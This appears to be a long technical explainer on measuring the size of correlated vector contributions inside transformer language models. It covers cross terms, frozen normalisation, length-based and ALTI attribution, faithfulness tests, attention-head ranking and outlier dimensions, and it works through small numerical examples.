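# How to measure the size of correlated vector contributions to a neural network's internal state

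## An internal state as a sum of correlated vectors

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. A vector is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. This vector is the network's internal state at that token. Each layer computes a new vector and adds it to the state, and a final step converts the resulting sum into a score for every possible next token.

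Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks reach their outputs, often want to know which of the added vectors matter most, and they usually rank the vectors by size to find out. Some of the vectors reinforce each other and others nearly cancel, so measures of size that all seem sensible give different rankings. The calculation would be routine if the vectors pointed in unrelated directions. Since about 1960, statisticians have disputed a closely related question, how to divide the credit for a prediction among correlated predictors, and several of the measures now available for neural networks come from that dispute.

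### How the sum arises

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. For a token i, a head multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector of every token j up to and including i by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, rescales the results and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, called the attention weights αᵢⱼ. It then multiplies each value by its attention weight, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O, which returns it to the full width of the internal state.

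Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same vector as multiplying each term and adding afterwards, so the output matrix can move inside the sum:

head output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ṽⱼ, where ṽⱼ = xⱼ W_V W_O

In this formula xⱼ is the vector that the head reads at token j, W_V is the matrix that produces values, and ṽⱼ is the projected value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) used this form to rank tokens in the language model BERT by the length of αᵢⱼṽⱼ instead of by the attention weight alone.

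Multi-head attention is usually described as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the resulting vector by one large matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) split that matrix into one block per head and showed that multiplying each head's output by its own block and adding the results gives the same vector. An attention layer's output is therefore a double sum, over heads and over tokens.

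That output goes into the residual stream, the running vector for a token. So does the output of the other kind of layer, the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the network looks up in a learned table, and by the last layer it has become

final state = embedding + Σ (head outputs, all layers) + Σ (MLP outputs, all layers)

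*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) extends the sum to the model's output scores. A matrix turns the final state into scores, so each score also splits into one term per component. An MLP's output enters the sum as a single vector. Because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to its input, no exact rule divides its output among the parts of that input.

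We call each added vector a contribution, v₁ to vₙ, and their total the summed output, o. The contributions may come from tokens within one head, heads within one layer, or layers within the whole network, and the arithmetic is the same in each case.

### The cross terms

The length, or L2 norm, of a vector v, written |v|, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The dot product u·v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, so v·v = |v|². Dividing u·v by |u||v| gives the cosine of the angle between u and v. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

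To find the squared length of the summed output, write it as o·o, replace each o by v₁ + … + vₙ, and multiply out. Every contribution meets itself once, and every pair of contributions meets twice:

|o|² = Σ |vᵢ|² + 2 Σ vᵢ·vⱼ (the second sum runs over all pairs i < j)

The products in the second sum are the cross terms. They are zero when all contributions are orthogonal, and the formula reduces to Pythagoras's theorem. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4) add to (3, 4), and their squared lengths, 9 and 16, add to 25. The first vector then unambiguously accounts for 36% of the total squared length and the second for 64%. The projection share, vᵢ·o divided by |o|², gives the same percentages because vᵢ·o equals |vᵢ|² when the other contributions are orthogonal to vᵢ.

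These measures no longer agree when the cross terms are nonzero. The difficulty of measuring size comes from these terms, because each one depends on two contributions and the sum does not determine how to divide it between them. Plain length leaves the cross terms out. The projection share splits each one equally between the two contributions, which is a natural choice but not the only one.

Three vectors with two coordinates each are enough to make the measures disagree:

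| Contribution | Coordinates | Squared length | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (6, 1) | 37 | 6.08 |
| b | (−5, 1) | 26 | 5.10 |
| c | (1, 2) | 5 | 2.24 |
| summed output o | (2, 4) | 20 | 4.47 |

The squared lengths of a, b and c add to 68, more than three times the squared length of o, which is 20. The difference comes from the cross terms: a·b = −29, a·c = 8 and b·c = −3. These add to −24, and each counts twice, so the squared length of o is 68 − 48 = 20. The largest cross term is a·b, because a and b are long and point in nearly opposite directions (their cosine is −0.94). Their sum is (1, 2), which equals c, so the two longest vectors together contribute the same amount as the shortest.

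Real networks are less extreme, but their cross terms are still substantial. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the projected value vector of the first token has a cosine of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, while the later ones have a cosine of about +0.2 with each other. Even small cosines add up over many pairs. If 100 vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.2 between any two, their squared lengths add to 100, while the cross terms from the 4,950 pairs add 1,980, or 95% of the squared length of the sum.

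The contributions of different layers can also partly cancel. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosines between what different layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, the cosines between adjacent layers were typically between −0.3 and −0.15 and reached −0.4. The cosine between independent random vectors with 4,096 coordinates would typically be within 0.016 of zero. Models learn this opposition during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21% and then strengthened. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack it.

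*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the residual stream it is added to, using ten mathematics problems given to Llama 3.1 70B. The cosines were positive for a short stretch near the start, mostly negative (opposing the stream) through the rest of the first half of the network, and mostly positive (reinforcing it) in the second half. The sample is small, but the sign change was sharp.

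### Freezing the normalisation scale

One operation interrupts the sum. In current models each layer normalises the residual stream before it reads it, and the network normalises once more before it computes the final scores. Layer normalisation subtracts from a vector y the mean m(y) of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation s(y), multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight from a list γ, and adds learned constants β:

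LN(y) = γ ⊙ (y − m(y)) / s(y) + β

The sign ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Many recent models use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the mean and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. As Elhage and colleagues point out, everything in the formula except the division is a fixed linear operation plus a constant, so the linear part can be applied to each contribution separately. But the divisor depends on all the contributions together, so it can't be computed from each one alone.

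The usual remedy is to run the network once, note the divisor, and from then on treat it as a constant. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, wrote this out as a distributive law. If y is the sum of vectors yⱼ, then

LN(y) = Σⱼ γ ⊙ (yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y) + β

This is exact for the given input, because s(y) is the number the network actually divided by. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) carried the observed divisors through every layer of BERT and recovered its final vectors to within 10⁻⁷. Attention weights also depend on the input, and the sum over tokens likewise uses their observed values. This practice is still in use. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) holds both the divisors and the attention weights constant to trace effects through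 a network as if it were linear.

A frozen divisor can't be used to predict the state that the network would have reached without a contribution, because the divisor would then have been different. For example, RMSNorm with all learned weights equal to 1 divides o = (2, 4) by √10, about 3.16, which gives (0.63, 1.26). With that divisor frozen, the contribution c = (1, 2) supplies (0.32, 0.63), half of the result. If c is removed before normalising, the remaining vector is (1, 2), the divisor falls to 1.58, and the result is again (0.63, 1.26). The result is the same because c only lengthened the vector, and the division undoes any lengthening.

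*READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, argues that a token which only rescales the residual stream should get no credit, because it doesn't change the class score. Multiplying the token's contribution by the classifier's weights gives it some credit anyway. The part of the weight vector that causes this spurious credit made up 32% to 44% of the whole.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the gap in a language model, GPT-2 Small. They computed each attention head's effect on the score of the correct next token in two ways, by freezing the divisor and by subtracting the head's output and normalising again, which gives the true effect. Over 1,000 sequences, the two results differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect. The difference was zero when they retrained the model to work without normalisation,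 which leaves little doubt that the divisor causes the gap.

The frozen sum is still a correct account of the state the network actually computed. Mickus and colleagues rightly warn that the terms of their exact sum are not independent, because the scale applied to each term depends on the earlier states.

### Variation across inputs

So far the vectors have come from a single input. Interpretability researchers often run a network on thousands of texts to find which contributions make the state differ between texts. For this they need statistics on numbers recorded for each text, such as one coordinate of each contribution.

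The variance of such a number is the average of its squared deviation from its mean. The covariance of two numbers is the average product of their deviations. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which is the cosine between the two lists of deviations. The variance of a total therefore follows the same formula as the squared length of a sum, with covariances in place of dot products. For whole vectors, the variance and covariance are the sums of their values over all coordinates.

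Suppose a contribution x takes the values 3, −3, 3, −3 over four inputs, and a contribution y takes the values −2, 2, −2, 2 over the same inputs. Their total is 1, −1, 1, −1. The variances of x and y are 9 and 4, their covariance is −6, and the variance of the total is 9 + 4 − 12 = 1.

R² is the fraction of a target's variance that the best linear combination of a set of predictors reproduces. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the error's variance to the target's variance. Mickus and colleagues used it to measure how close to linear BERT's feed-forward layers are. They fitted a linear map from each layer's input to its output on almost 900,000 tokens and found that the map failed to reproduce 30% to 60% of the output's variance, which corresponds to an R² between 0.4 and 0.7.

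R² can mislead as a measure of contributions because it relies on refitting, which means choosing new coefficients for the vectors. In the example above, x alone has an R² of 1 for the total because one third of x reproduces it perfectly, but the network adds all of x and then y. Measures such as dominance weights, which average the gain in R² over all orders of adding predictors, depend on refitting too. Refitting also removes the distinction between a, b and c. The summed output o equals both 2c and 2a + 2b, so either c alone or a and b together can reproduce it without the rest.

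### Four meanings of size

Much of the disagreement over measures is a disagreement over the question. "How big is it?" can mean at least four things.

The length |v| of a contribution v is the distance the state o would move if v were removed, since removal leaves o − v. This is exact as long as only v is removed and the other contributions stay the same. In the example, removing a would move the state farthest, by 6.08.

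The natural way to describe how much of the total each contribution supplies is to give each one a share, with the shares adding up to the whole. If the shares measure how far each contribution extends in the direction of o, then b's share is negative, because its dot product with o is −6, even though b is longer than o.

One measure of a contribution's size is how much of the variation across inputs it accounts for. A contribution that is the same for every text accounts for none of this variation, even if it is long and supplies a good part of every state.

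One way to measure a contribution's size is by how much it changes what the network does, which depends on everything downstream, including the normalisation. Contribution c supplies half of o, and removing it moves the state by 2.24. But if the network normalises o before using it, removing c would not change the network's behaviour.

A measure can be useful for answering one of these questions and poor for another. Much of the criticism in this literature comes from judging a measure on a question its inventors were not trying to answer.

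### Two tests of a ranking

To compare measures by experiment, researchers mostly rely on a pair of tests from work on text classifiers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of such classifiers, define them for a text x and a set r of words that some method has ranked as most important. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted from the full text. Then

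comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's output changes when the top-ranked items are removed, and a larger change is better. Sufficiency measures the change when only the top-ranked items are kept, so a smaller change is better. Suppose a model rates a film review positive with probability 0.90. If the probability falls to 0.30 without the top-ranked words and to 0.85 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good scores.

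Because the result depends on how many words are removed, DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and they report a random ranking for comparison. On film reviews, their best ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for a random one. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, ranking by attention did worse than a random ranking on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.583 against 0.487).

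The same tests apply to contributions with little change. Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the projected value vectors of the chosen tokens to zero in every layer, let the effects carry through later layers, and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. If a ranking is good, zeroing the vectors of the top-ranked tokens should raise perplexity sharply, while zeroing those of the bottom-ranked tokens should hardly raise it at all.

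DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure an explanation's faithfulness an open question, and later work supports their caution. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that a procedure designed to game the tests raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65 on one of the benchmark's datasets, without changing the model's accuracy on the task. Ordinary language models have no such procedure built in, but the scores evidently depend on how a model behaves when parts of its input are missing, as well as on the quality of the ranking.

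Cancellation causes a different problem, which arises even without gaming. Ranking the three example vectors by length puts a and b first, since each is more than twice as long as c. The comprehensiveness test removes a and b and leaves c, which is (1, 2). The sufficiency test removes c and leaves a + b, which is also (1, 2). The rest of the network receives the same state in both tests, so the change in output is the same whatever the network does next. A ranking passes both tests only if the change is large in the comprehensiveness test and small in the sufficiency test, so the ranking by length must fail at least one of them.

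## The length of each contribution

Researchers who wanted to know which earlier tokens mattered to an attention head used to look at its attention weights. But the head multiplies each weight by a vector, and a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. In 2020 Kobayashi and colleagues proposed ranking tokens by the length of the product:

size of token j = |αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)| = αᵢⱼ |f(xⱼ)|, where f(xⱼ) = (xⱼ W_V + b_V) W_O

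Here f(xⱼ) is the projected value vector, including a learned constant b_V that BERT adds to every value. Suppose a head gives a separator token a weight of 0.8 and a noun a weight of 0.2, and their projected value vectors have lengths 0.5 and 4. The separator has the larger attention weight, but the noun's contribution is longer (0.8 versus 0.4).

Gradients, another common measure, also leave out the length of f(xⱼ). If the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient of the head's output with respect to f(xⱼ) is just αᵢⱼ.

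### Special tokens and frequent words in BERT

The proposal matters only if the lengths vary. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia sequences of about 122 tokens each through BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The coefficient of variation of |f(x)|, its standard deviation divided by its mean, averaged 0.22 over the heads. In the head with the widest spread, the longest vector measured 12.66 and the shortest 0.96. Most of the variation comes from the value and output matrices, which stretch some directions more than others. The vectors that enter the head vary less, with a coefficient of 0.12, because layer normalisation has just rescaled them.

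A typical spread of 22% is modest, but it matters because the short vectors belong to the tokens with the largest attention weights. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator token that BERT's input format places after each paragraph, −0.34 for the special token at the start of the input, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. A rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 (fully reversed) to 1 (identical).

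This helped explain an odd result from earlier work. BERT's heads put large weights on separators, yet changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. The earlier researchers had guessed that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information to collect. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so they can't all be zero, but the head can still contribute little by putting most of its weight on a vector that is close to zero. The measured lengths fit that guess well.

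Word frequency showed a similar pattern. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) and the length of its vector was 0.75, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was 0.06. Leaving out special tokens, periods and commas changed these correlations to 0.69 and 0.28.

### A test on word alignment

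These results show that length differs from attention weight, but not that it is the better measure. To compare the two against an outside standard, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small transformer to translate German into English. They linked each English word either to the German word with the largest attention weight or to the one with the longest contribution. They then scored the links by alignment error rate, which is lower when the links are closer to a reference alignment.

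At each step the model reads the English word it has just produced and predicts the next one, so the links could belong to either word. The researchers tried both. The error rates are in percent, averaged over five training runs:

| Links assigned to | Layers | By attention weight | By length |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word being predicted | average | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| the word being predicted | best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
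| the word just read | average | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| the word just read | best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Length gave better results in every row. Its best result falls between those of two programs built for word alignment, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0). In a second model with eight heads per layer instead of four, the gap in the last row was wider, 38.7 against 26.3. The main cause was again a special token, this time the end-of-sentence token. It received heavy attention but had a short vector, so ranking by length removed many false links.

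Length was much less reliable for choosing a layer. The layer with the longest contributions on average had an error rate of 25.0 for the word just read, equal to the best layer's, but 83.0 for the word being predicted, far worse than an average layer's. The contributions were longest where the model matched the word it had just read, so a researcher using length to find alignments for the word being predicted would have chosen the wrong layer.

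### The context-mixing ratio

A head's output is only part of what enters the state. In 2021 Kobayashi and colleagues extended the method to BERT's whole attention block, which adds the token's previous vector to the attention output (the residual connection) and then applies layer normalisation. With the divisor frozen, they split the block's output into two vectors. The context part contains everything that attention brings in from other tokens. The preserved part contains what comes from the token itself, through the residual connection and through its attention to itself. The context-mixing ratio compares their lengths:

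r = |context part| / (|context part| + |preserved part|)

An earlier method had assumed, without measuring it, that attention and the residual connection always matter equally, which makes r about 50%. The measured ratios were much lower. These are averages over the Wikipedia sequences, in percent:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
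| lengths, attention only | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| attention weights, with an equal share assumed for the residual connection | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| lengths, attention and residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| lengths, attention, residual connection and layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

The ratio for individual tokens in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. In the middle and later layers, it was 19% to 30% for the placeholder that stands in for a hidden word, compared with 15% to 20% for tokens overall. That makes sense, since BERT can only fill in a hidden word from its context.

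Kobayashi and colleagues traced the low ratios to several causes. The value and output matrices, taken over all heads, shrink a typical random vector to 0.88 of its length in BERT-base. Heads also give much of their attention weight to vectors that are already short. The learned weights in layer normalisation shrink the attention part more than the residual part, which explains the drop in the ratio from 22.3% to 18.8%. In very small versions of BERT, the matrices lengthen vectors and the ratio is higher, at 37% in BERT-tiny compared with 15% in BERT-large.

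The low ratios may explain why other researchers could replace many heads' learned attention patterns with uniform ones with little loss in performance. But the ratio compares lengths, so a value of 18.8% doesn't mean that 18.8% of the new state comes from context. If the two parts were orthogonal, lengths in the proportion 18.8 to 81.2 would give the context part only about 5% of the squared length. If they were not orthogonal, their lengths alone would not determine how to divide the state between them.

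### What length measures exactly

Length measures only displacement, which is how far the state moves when a contribution is deleted. It ignores direction, so v and −v have the same length. In the running example, a, b and c have lengths 6.08, 5.10 and 2.24. The vector b ranks second even though it points against the output and deleting it would make the state longer. Kobayashi and colleagues justified their measure in 2020 by arguing that a larger vector contributes more to the sum. This is true of displacement, but if "contributes" means supplying part of o, then b contributes a negative amount.

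Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, turned lengths into shares by dividing the length of each token's contribution by the sum of all the lengths. The resulting weights add to 1, as attention weights do. They used how spread out these weights are at each word, and how much they shift from one word to the next, to predict how long people take to read the word. Taking lengths into account improved the predictions over plain attention weights. This gives some support for using length to measure contributions, though a good fit to human readers is only indirect evidence about GPT-2.

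In the running example, the same division assigns 45% to a, 38% to b and 17% to c. These shares add to 100% only because the calculation divides by the sum of the lengths, 13.4, which is three times the length of o. The calculation also assigns b a large positive share even though b makes o shorter.

The length of a contribution v limits its direct effect on later measurements of the state. If a later step measures the state o along a direction r of length 1, it computes o·r. Deleting v changes the result by v·r, whose absolute value is at most |v|. A very short contribution therefore can't have a large direct effect on any such measurement, and neither can several short ones together if the sum of their lengths is small.

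The guarantee does not work in reverse. If the later step reads only the second coordinate, deleting a or b changes the value it reads by 1 and deleting c changes it by 2, so the shortest contribution has the largest effect. A few coordinates with extreme values can also dominate a length, even if no later step uses them. Length should therefore be better at identifying contributions that a network can do without than those it needs. Researchers have since tested length against projection onto o, which takes direction into account.

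### How grouping changes the ranking

A ranking by length also depends on what counts as one contribution. The lengths of a and b add to 11.2, but merging them gives a single contribution, c, with a length of only 2.24. Merging two contributions u and v never raises their total length, because |u + v| is at most |u| + |v|, and it lowers the total unless u and v point in the same direction. Splitting a contribution can raise the total without limit. For example, c is also the sum of (101, 2) and (−100, 0), whose lengths add to about 201.

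This can change the context-mixing ratio substantially. Kobayashi and colleagues added the vectors from all the other tokens together, then measured the length of the sum as the context part. Suppose a and b came from two other tokens and c was the preserved part. Adding a and b first gives a ratio of 2.24 / (2.24 + 2.24), or 50%. Adding their separate lengths gives 11.2 / (11.2 + 2.24), or 83%. If contributions from different tokens partly cancel in BERT, the second method would give a higher ratio there too.

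Their translation experiment used both kinds of grouping. To find word links within a layer, they added the heads' vectors for each German word and measured the length of the sum. To find the layer with the longest contributions, they measured the length of each head's vector separately and added the lengths. If a layer's heads largely cancelled each other, the first method would give a small value and the second a large one.

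How a constant is counted can also change the lengths. The attention weights add to 1, so the constant b_V adds the same vector, b_V W_O, to the head's output however the head distributes its attention. Kobayashi and colleagues counted this vector as part of every token's vector. It could equally be counted as a separate contribution, which would leave the head's output unchanged but change the length of every token's vector.

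One can reply that a measure of displacement should behave this way, because deleting a and b together moves the state by only 2.24, however far deleting each alone would move it. On this view, the grouping should follow the deletion in question. Researchers who want to know what would happen without a whole head should add up everything the head writes and then measure the sum. This works for a specific deletion but helps less with a general ranking of contributions to the state, because tokens, heads and layers are all reasonable units and can give different answers.

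### Comparing lengths across layers

Raw lengths are also hard to compare between layers, because the residual stream usually gets longer with depth. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network, so it is almost five times as long at layer 41 as at layer 5. A contribution of length 10 is therefore a much smaller part of the stream at the later layer.

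The residual stream grows partly through addition alone, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows in a short derivation. If each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1, the cross terms are zero on average, so the expected squared length of the sum is L and its length is about √L. A new vector of length 1 is therefore about half as long as the stream after 4 layers, and about a tenth as long after 100.

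This kind of growth slows down, though. It would be only 1.4% from the 36th vector to the 37th, while the stream in GPT2-XL keeps growing by 4.5% per layer. The later layers must be adding longer vectors, or vectors more closely aligned with the stream. A vector orthogonal to the stream has to be about 30% as long as the stream to make it grow by 4.5%, since √(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.30.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that as the stream grows, later layers have to write larger and larger updates to change its direction. Direction matters most here because the next layer normalises the stream before reading it. Weight decay, a common part of training that penalises large weights, works against these larger updates. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, however, the stream gets shorter over part of the network.

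The natural correction is to divide the length of each contribution by the length of the stream. Csordás and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 70B. The relative length of what each layer adds stayed fairly constant through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. When they skipped one layer at a time, the later layers were as important as the earlier ones for predicting the next token, even though most of them added relatively little to the stream. But the later layers had much less influence on the computations of the layers after them and on predictions further along in the text. Relative length therefore tracked these two kinds of influence, but not a layer's importance for predicting the next token.

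Architecture also affects lengths. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 pretrained models from 9 families and found that the learned weights by which each layer multiplies its normalised input tend to grow with depth, most clearly in front of the MLPs. They argue that these weights encode which layer is reading the stream, whereas most earlier work treats the stream's growth as a defect and tries to suppress it. Their method sets the weights with a formula based on depth. At 1.3 billion parameters, models trained this way had streams with 4 to 100 times the variance of those in ordinary models, which makes them roughly 2 to 10 times as long. These models also predicted text better. A difference in vector length between two models may therefore reflect the design of their normalisation more than what the vectors do.

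Some recent models no longer use a plain sum over layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, which has 93 layers in 8 blocks, forms the state at each reading point as a learned weighted combination of at most 9 earlier sources. Each block's vector then has a different weight, and so a different length, at each reading point. To measure the length of a contribution in such a model, researchers would have to include those weights, as Kobayashi and colleagues included attention weights in 2020.

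### Ranking attention heads by output length

Length should work best for finding attention heads that a model can do without. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of scoring heads in 14 models. For each input, they set the outputs of the lowest-scoring heads to zero. They measured how many heads they could remove this way before accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, changed by more than one percentage point.

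The most successful score overall was the average length of a head's output divided by the average for all heads in its layer. It ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. Using the best length-based or attention-based score for each model, the researchers could remove 12.2% of heads on average, compared with 4.6% using the usual sign of an idle head, heavy attention to the first token. Attention to the first token did worst on the OLMo-2 models, where they could remove about 2% of heads or less with it and 8% to 21% with the length-based score. On three models, however, attention to the first token did slightly better.

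Dividing by the layer average was necessary because raw lengths aren't comparable across layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a value vector of length 1.0 can be among the longest in the first layer and among the shortest in the last. However, the division compares each head only with others in its layer, so it can't show that a whole layer matters little.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured each head's output before the output matrix W_O, so their score isn't quite the displacement of the residual stream. They preferred this because W_O can make heads cancel each other. Measuring after W_O made little difference in the three models they checked, where they could remove 8.3% of heads on average, compared with 8.6% when measuring before it.

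It is harder to show that length identifies the heads that matter most. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that handle stories. They too scored heads by the length of their output before W_O, citing the 2020 proposal. They rated about 13,500 short passages for narrativity, the degree to which a text reads as a story. They then selected the heads whose output length had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with that rating, which were 2 heads in GPT-2 Small, 3 in Gemma 2 2B and 28 in Llama 3.1 8B.

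They then set the selected heads to zero and used 394 other passages rated by people to check whether the model's predictions got worse mainly on story-like texts. The correlation between narrativity and the increase in prediction error was −0.01 in GPT-2, 0.13 in Gemma and 0.27 in Llama. For random heads it was between −0.06 and 0.06. Individual MLP neurons, selected in the same way but by their activation, gave correlations of 0.65 to 0.84. Removing the selected heads also had only a small effect on generated stories. In Llama, it lowered three narrativity ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.09 to 0.20 points, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for random heads.

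The clearest effect was on a test of choosing the right ending for a story, given in four languages. Removing Llama's selected heads lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more than removing random ones. But on another narrative test, which asks questions about personal blog posts, accuracy was 2.2 points higher after removing the selected heads than after removing random ones.

Liu and colleagues selected heads by the rank correlation between the length of a head's output and how story-like the text was. Removing these heads had only a weak effect overall. But they were not the heads with the longest outputs, so the experiment doesn't test whether long outputs matter more than short ones. A rank correlation ignores scale, so a head whose output length grows from 0.01 to 0.02 as texts become more story-like can score as well as one whose output length grows from 1 to 2.

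## Distance between a contribution and the summed output

In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) proposed scoring each contribution by how close it is to the summed output, which takes direction into account. Like Kobayashi and colleagues, they split the output of BERT's attention block into one vector per token, holding the normalisation divisor fixed. They called the method ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions).

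The first reason for abandoning length came from measuring the directions of vectors on 500 sentences from film reviews. The block's outputs for different tokens tended to point in similar directions, but the contributions that add up to those outputs varied much more in direction. In the first layers, the contributions' directions were almost unrelated. Length ignores direction, so it leaves out much of what determines the sum.

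ALTI measures distance by adding up the absolute differences between coordinates. This is the L1 norm of the difference, written |·|₁. The score of a contribution v is

score(v) = max(0, |o|₁ − |o − v|₁)

and its share is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. A contribution equal to o gets the highest possible score, |o|₁. One that lies at least as far from o as the zero vector does gets nothing.

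Removing v from the output o leaves o − v, so the score also equals how much shorter the output would become, whereas the length of v is how far the output would move.

In the running example, o = (2, 4) has an L1 norm of 6:

| Contribution | Distance from o | 6 minus distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (6, 1) | 7 | −1 | 0% |
| b = (−5, 1) | 10 | −4 | 0% |
| c = (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 100% |

ALTI gives all the credit to c, the shortest contribution, which length ranks last. If a and b are merged, they form a second copy of c, and ALTI splits the credit equally between the two copies. ALTI therefore depends on how the contributions are grouped, as length does.

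The contribution a scores zero even though it points broadly the same way as o (their dot product is 16), because it overshoots. Its first coordinate is 6, while that of o is only 2. A contribution in exactly the direction of o scores highest when it equals o, and a longer one scores less. A contribution of 2o scores zero, the same as a contribution of nothing.

### Small contributions and clipping at zero

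Nearness can give the right size even when many small vectors build a large sum and none of them is close to the total. If 100 contributions each equal one hundredth of o, the distance from each to o is 99% of |o|₁. Subtracting this distance from |o|₁ leaves 1% of |o|₁ for each contribution, which is its correct share of the sum.

This works because the L1 norm treats coordinates separately. A coordinate of v adds its absolute value to the score if it has the same sign as the matching coordinate of o and is no larger in absolute value, and subtracts its absolute value if it has the opposite sign. If no contribution overshoots o in any coordinate, the scores before clipping add up to |o|₁.

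Clipping replaces negative scores with zero, so the scores no longer add up to the size of the output when contributions oppose each other. Suppose ten contributions have a single coordinate each, seven of them +1 and three −1, so that o = 4. Before clipping, the seven score 1 each and the three score −1 each, which adds up to 4. After clipping, the seven get 14.3% of the total each and the three get 0%, as if they were absent, even though they reduce the output from 7 to 4.

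Clipping can also set every score to zero, which leaves the shares undefined. Without c, the contributions a and b add to (1, 2), which has an L1 norm of 3. Their distances from that sum are 6 and 7, so both score zero. This is unlikely in BERT's attention block, because the token's own vector, carried over by the residual connection, usually makes up most of the output.

### Outlier dimensions and the L1 norm

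Ferrando and colleagues' second reason concerns outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest. The L2 norm squares each coordinate, so these few can dominate it. Suppose a vector has 768 coordinates, as in BERT-base, with one equal to 20 and the others equal to 1. The large coordinate accounts for 34% of the squared L2 norm but only 2.5% of the L1 norm.

Research on newer language models has found much larger values, called massive activations. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) counts an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median, and reports that such values first appear in the first layer's feed-forward network. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), outliers in the layers' outputs appear in fixed coordinates, at the start token and at tokens with little meaning,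 such as full stops. They persist through the middle layers and shrink in the last ones.

The size of the largest activations varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximums of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. At the depths where a model has very large activations, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance.

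The L1 norm only partly limits the influence of values like these. If one of 4,096 coordinates is 1,000 times as large as each of the others, it supplies 99.6% of the squared length and 20% of the L1 norm. Four such coordinates would supply about half of the L1 norm.

It is also unclear whether a good measure should give these coordinates less weight. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer, which are milder and more numerous than massive activations, help models predict frequent words. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites evidence that massive activations influence where heads attend and that removing them can make a model worse. However, scale doesn't make outliers inevitable. One group trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers by changing the optimiser.

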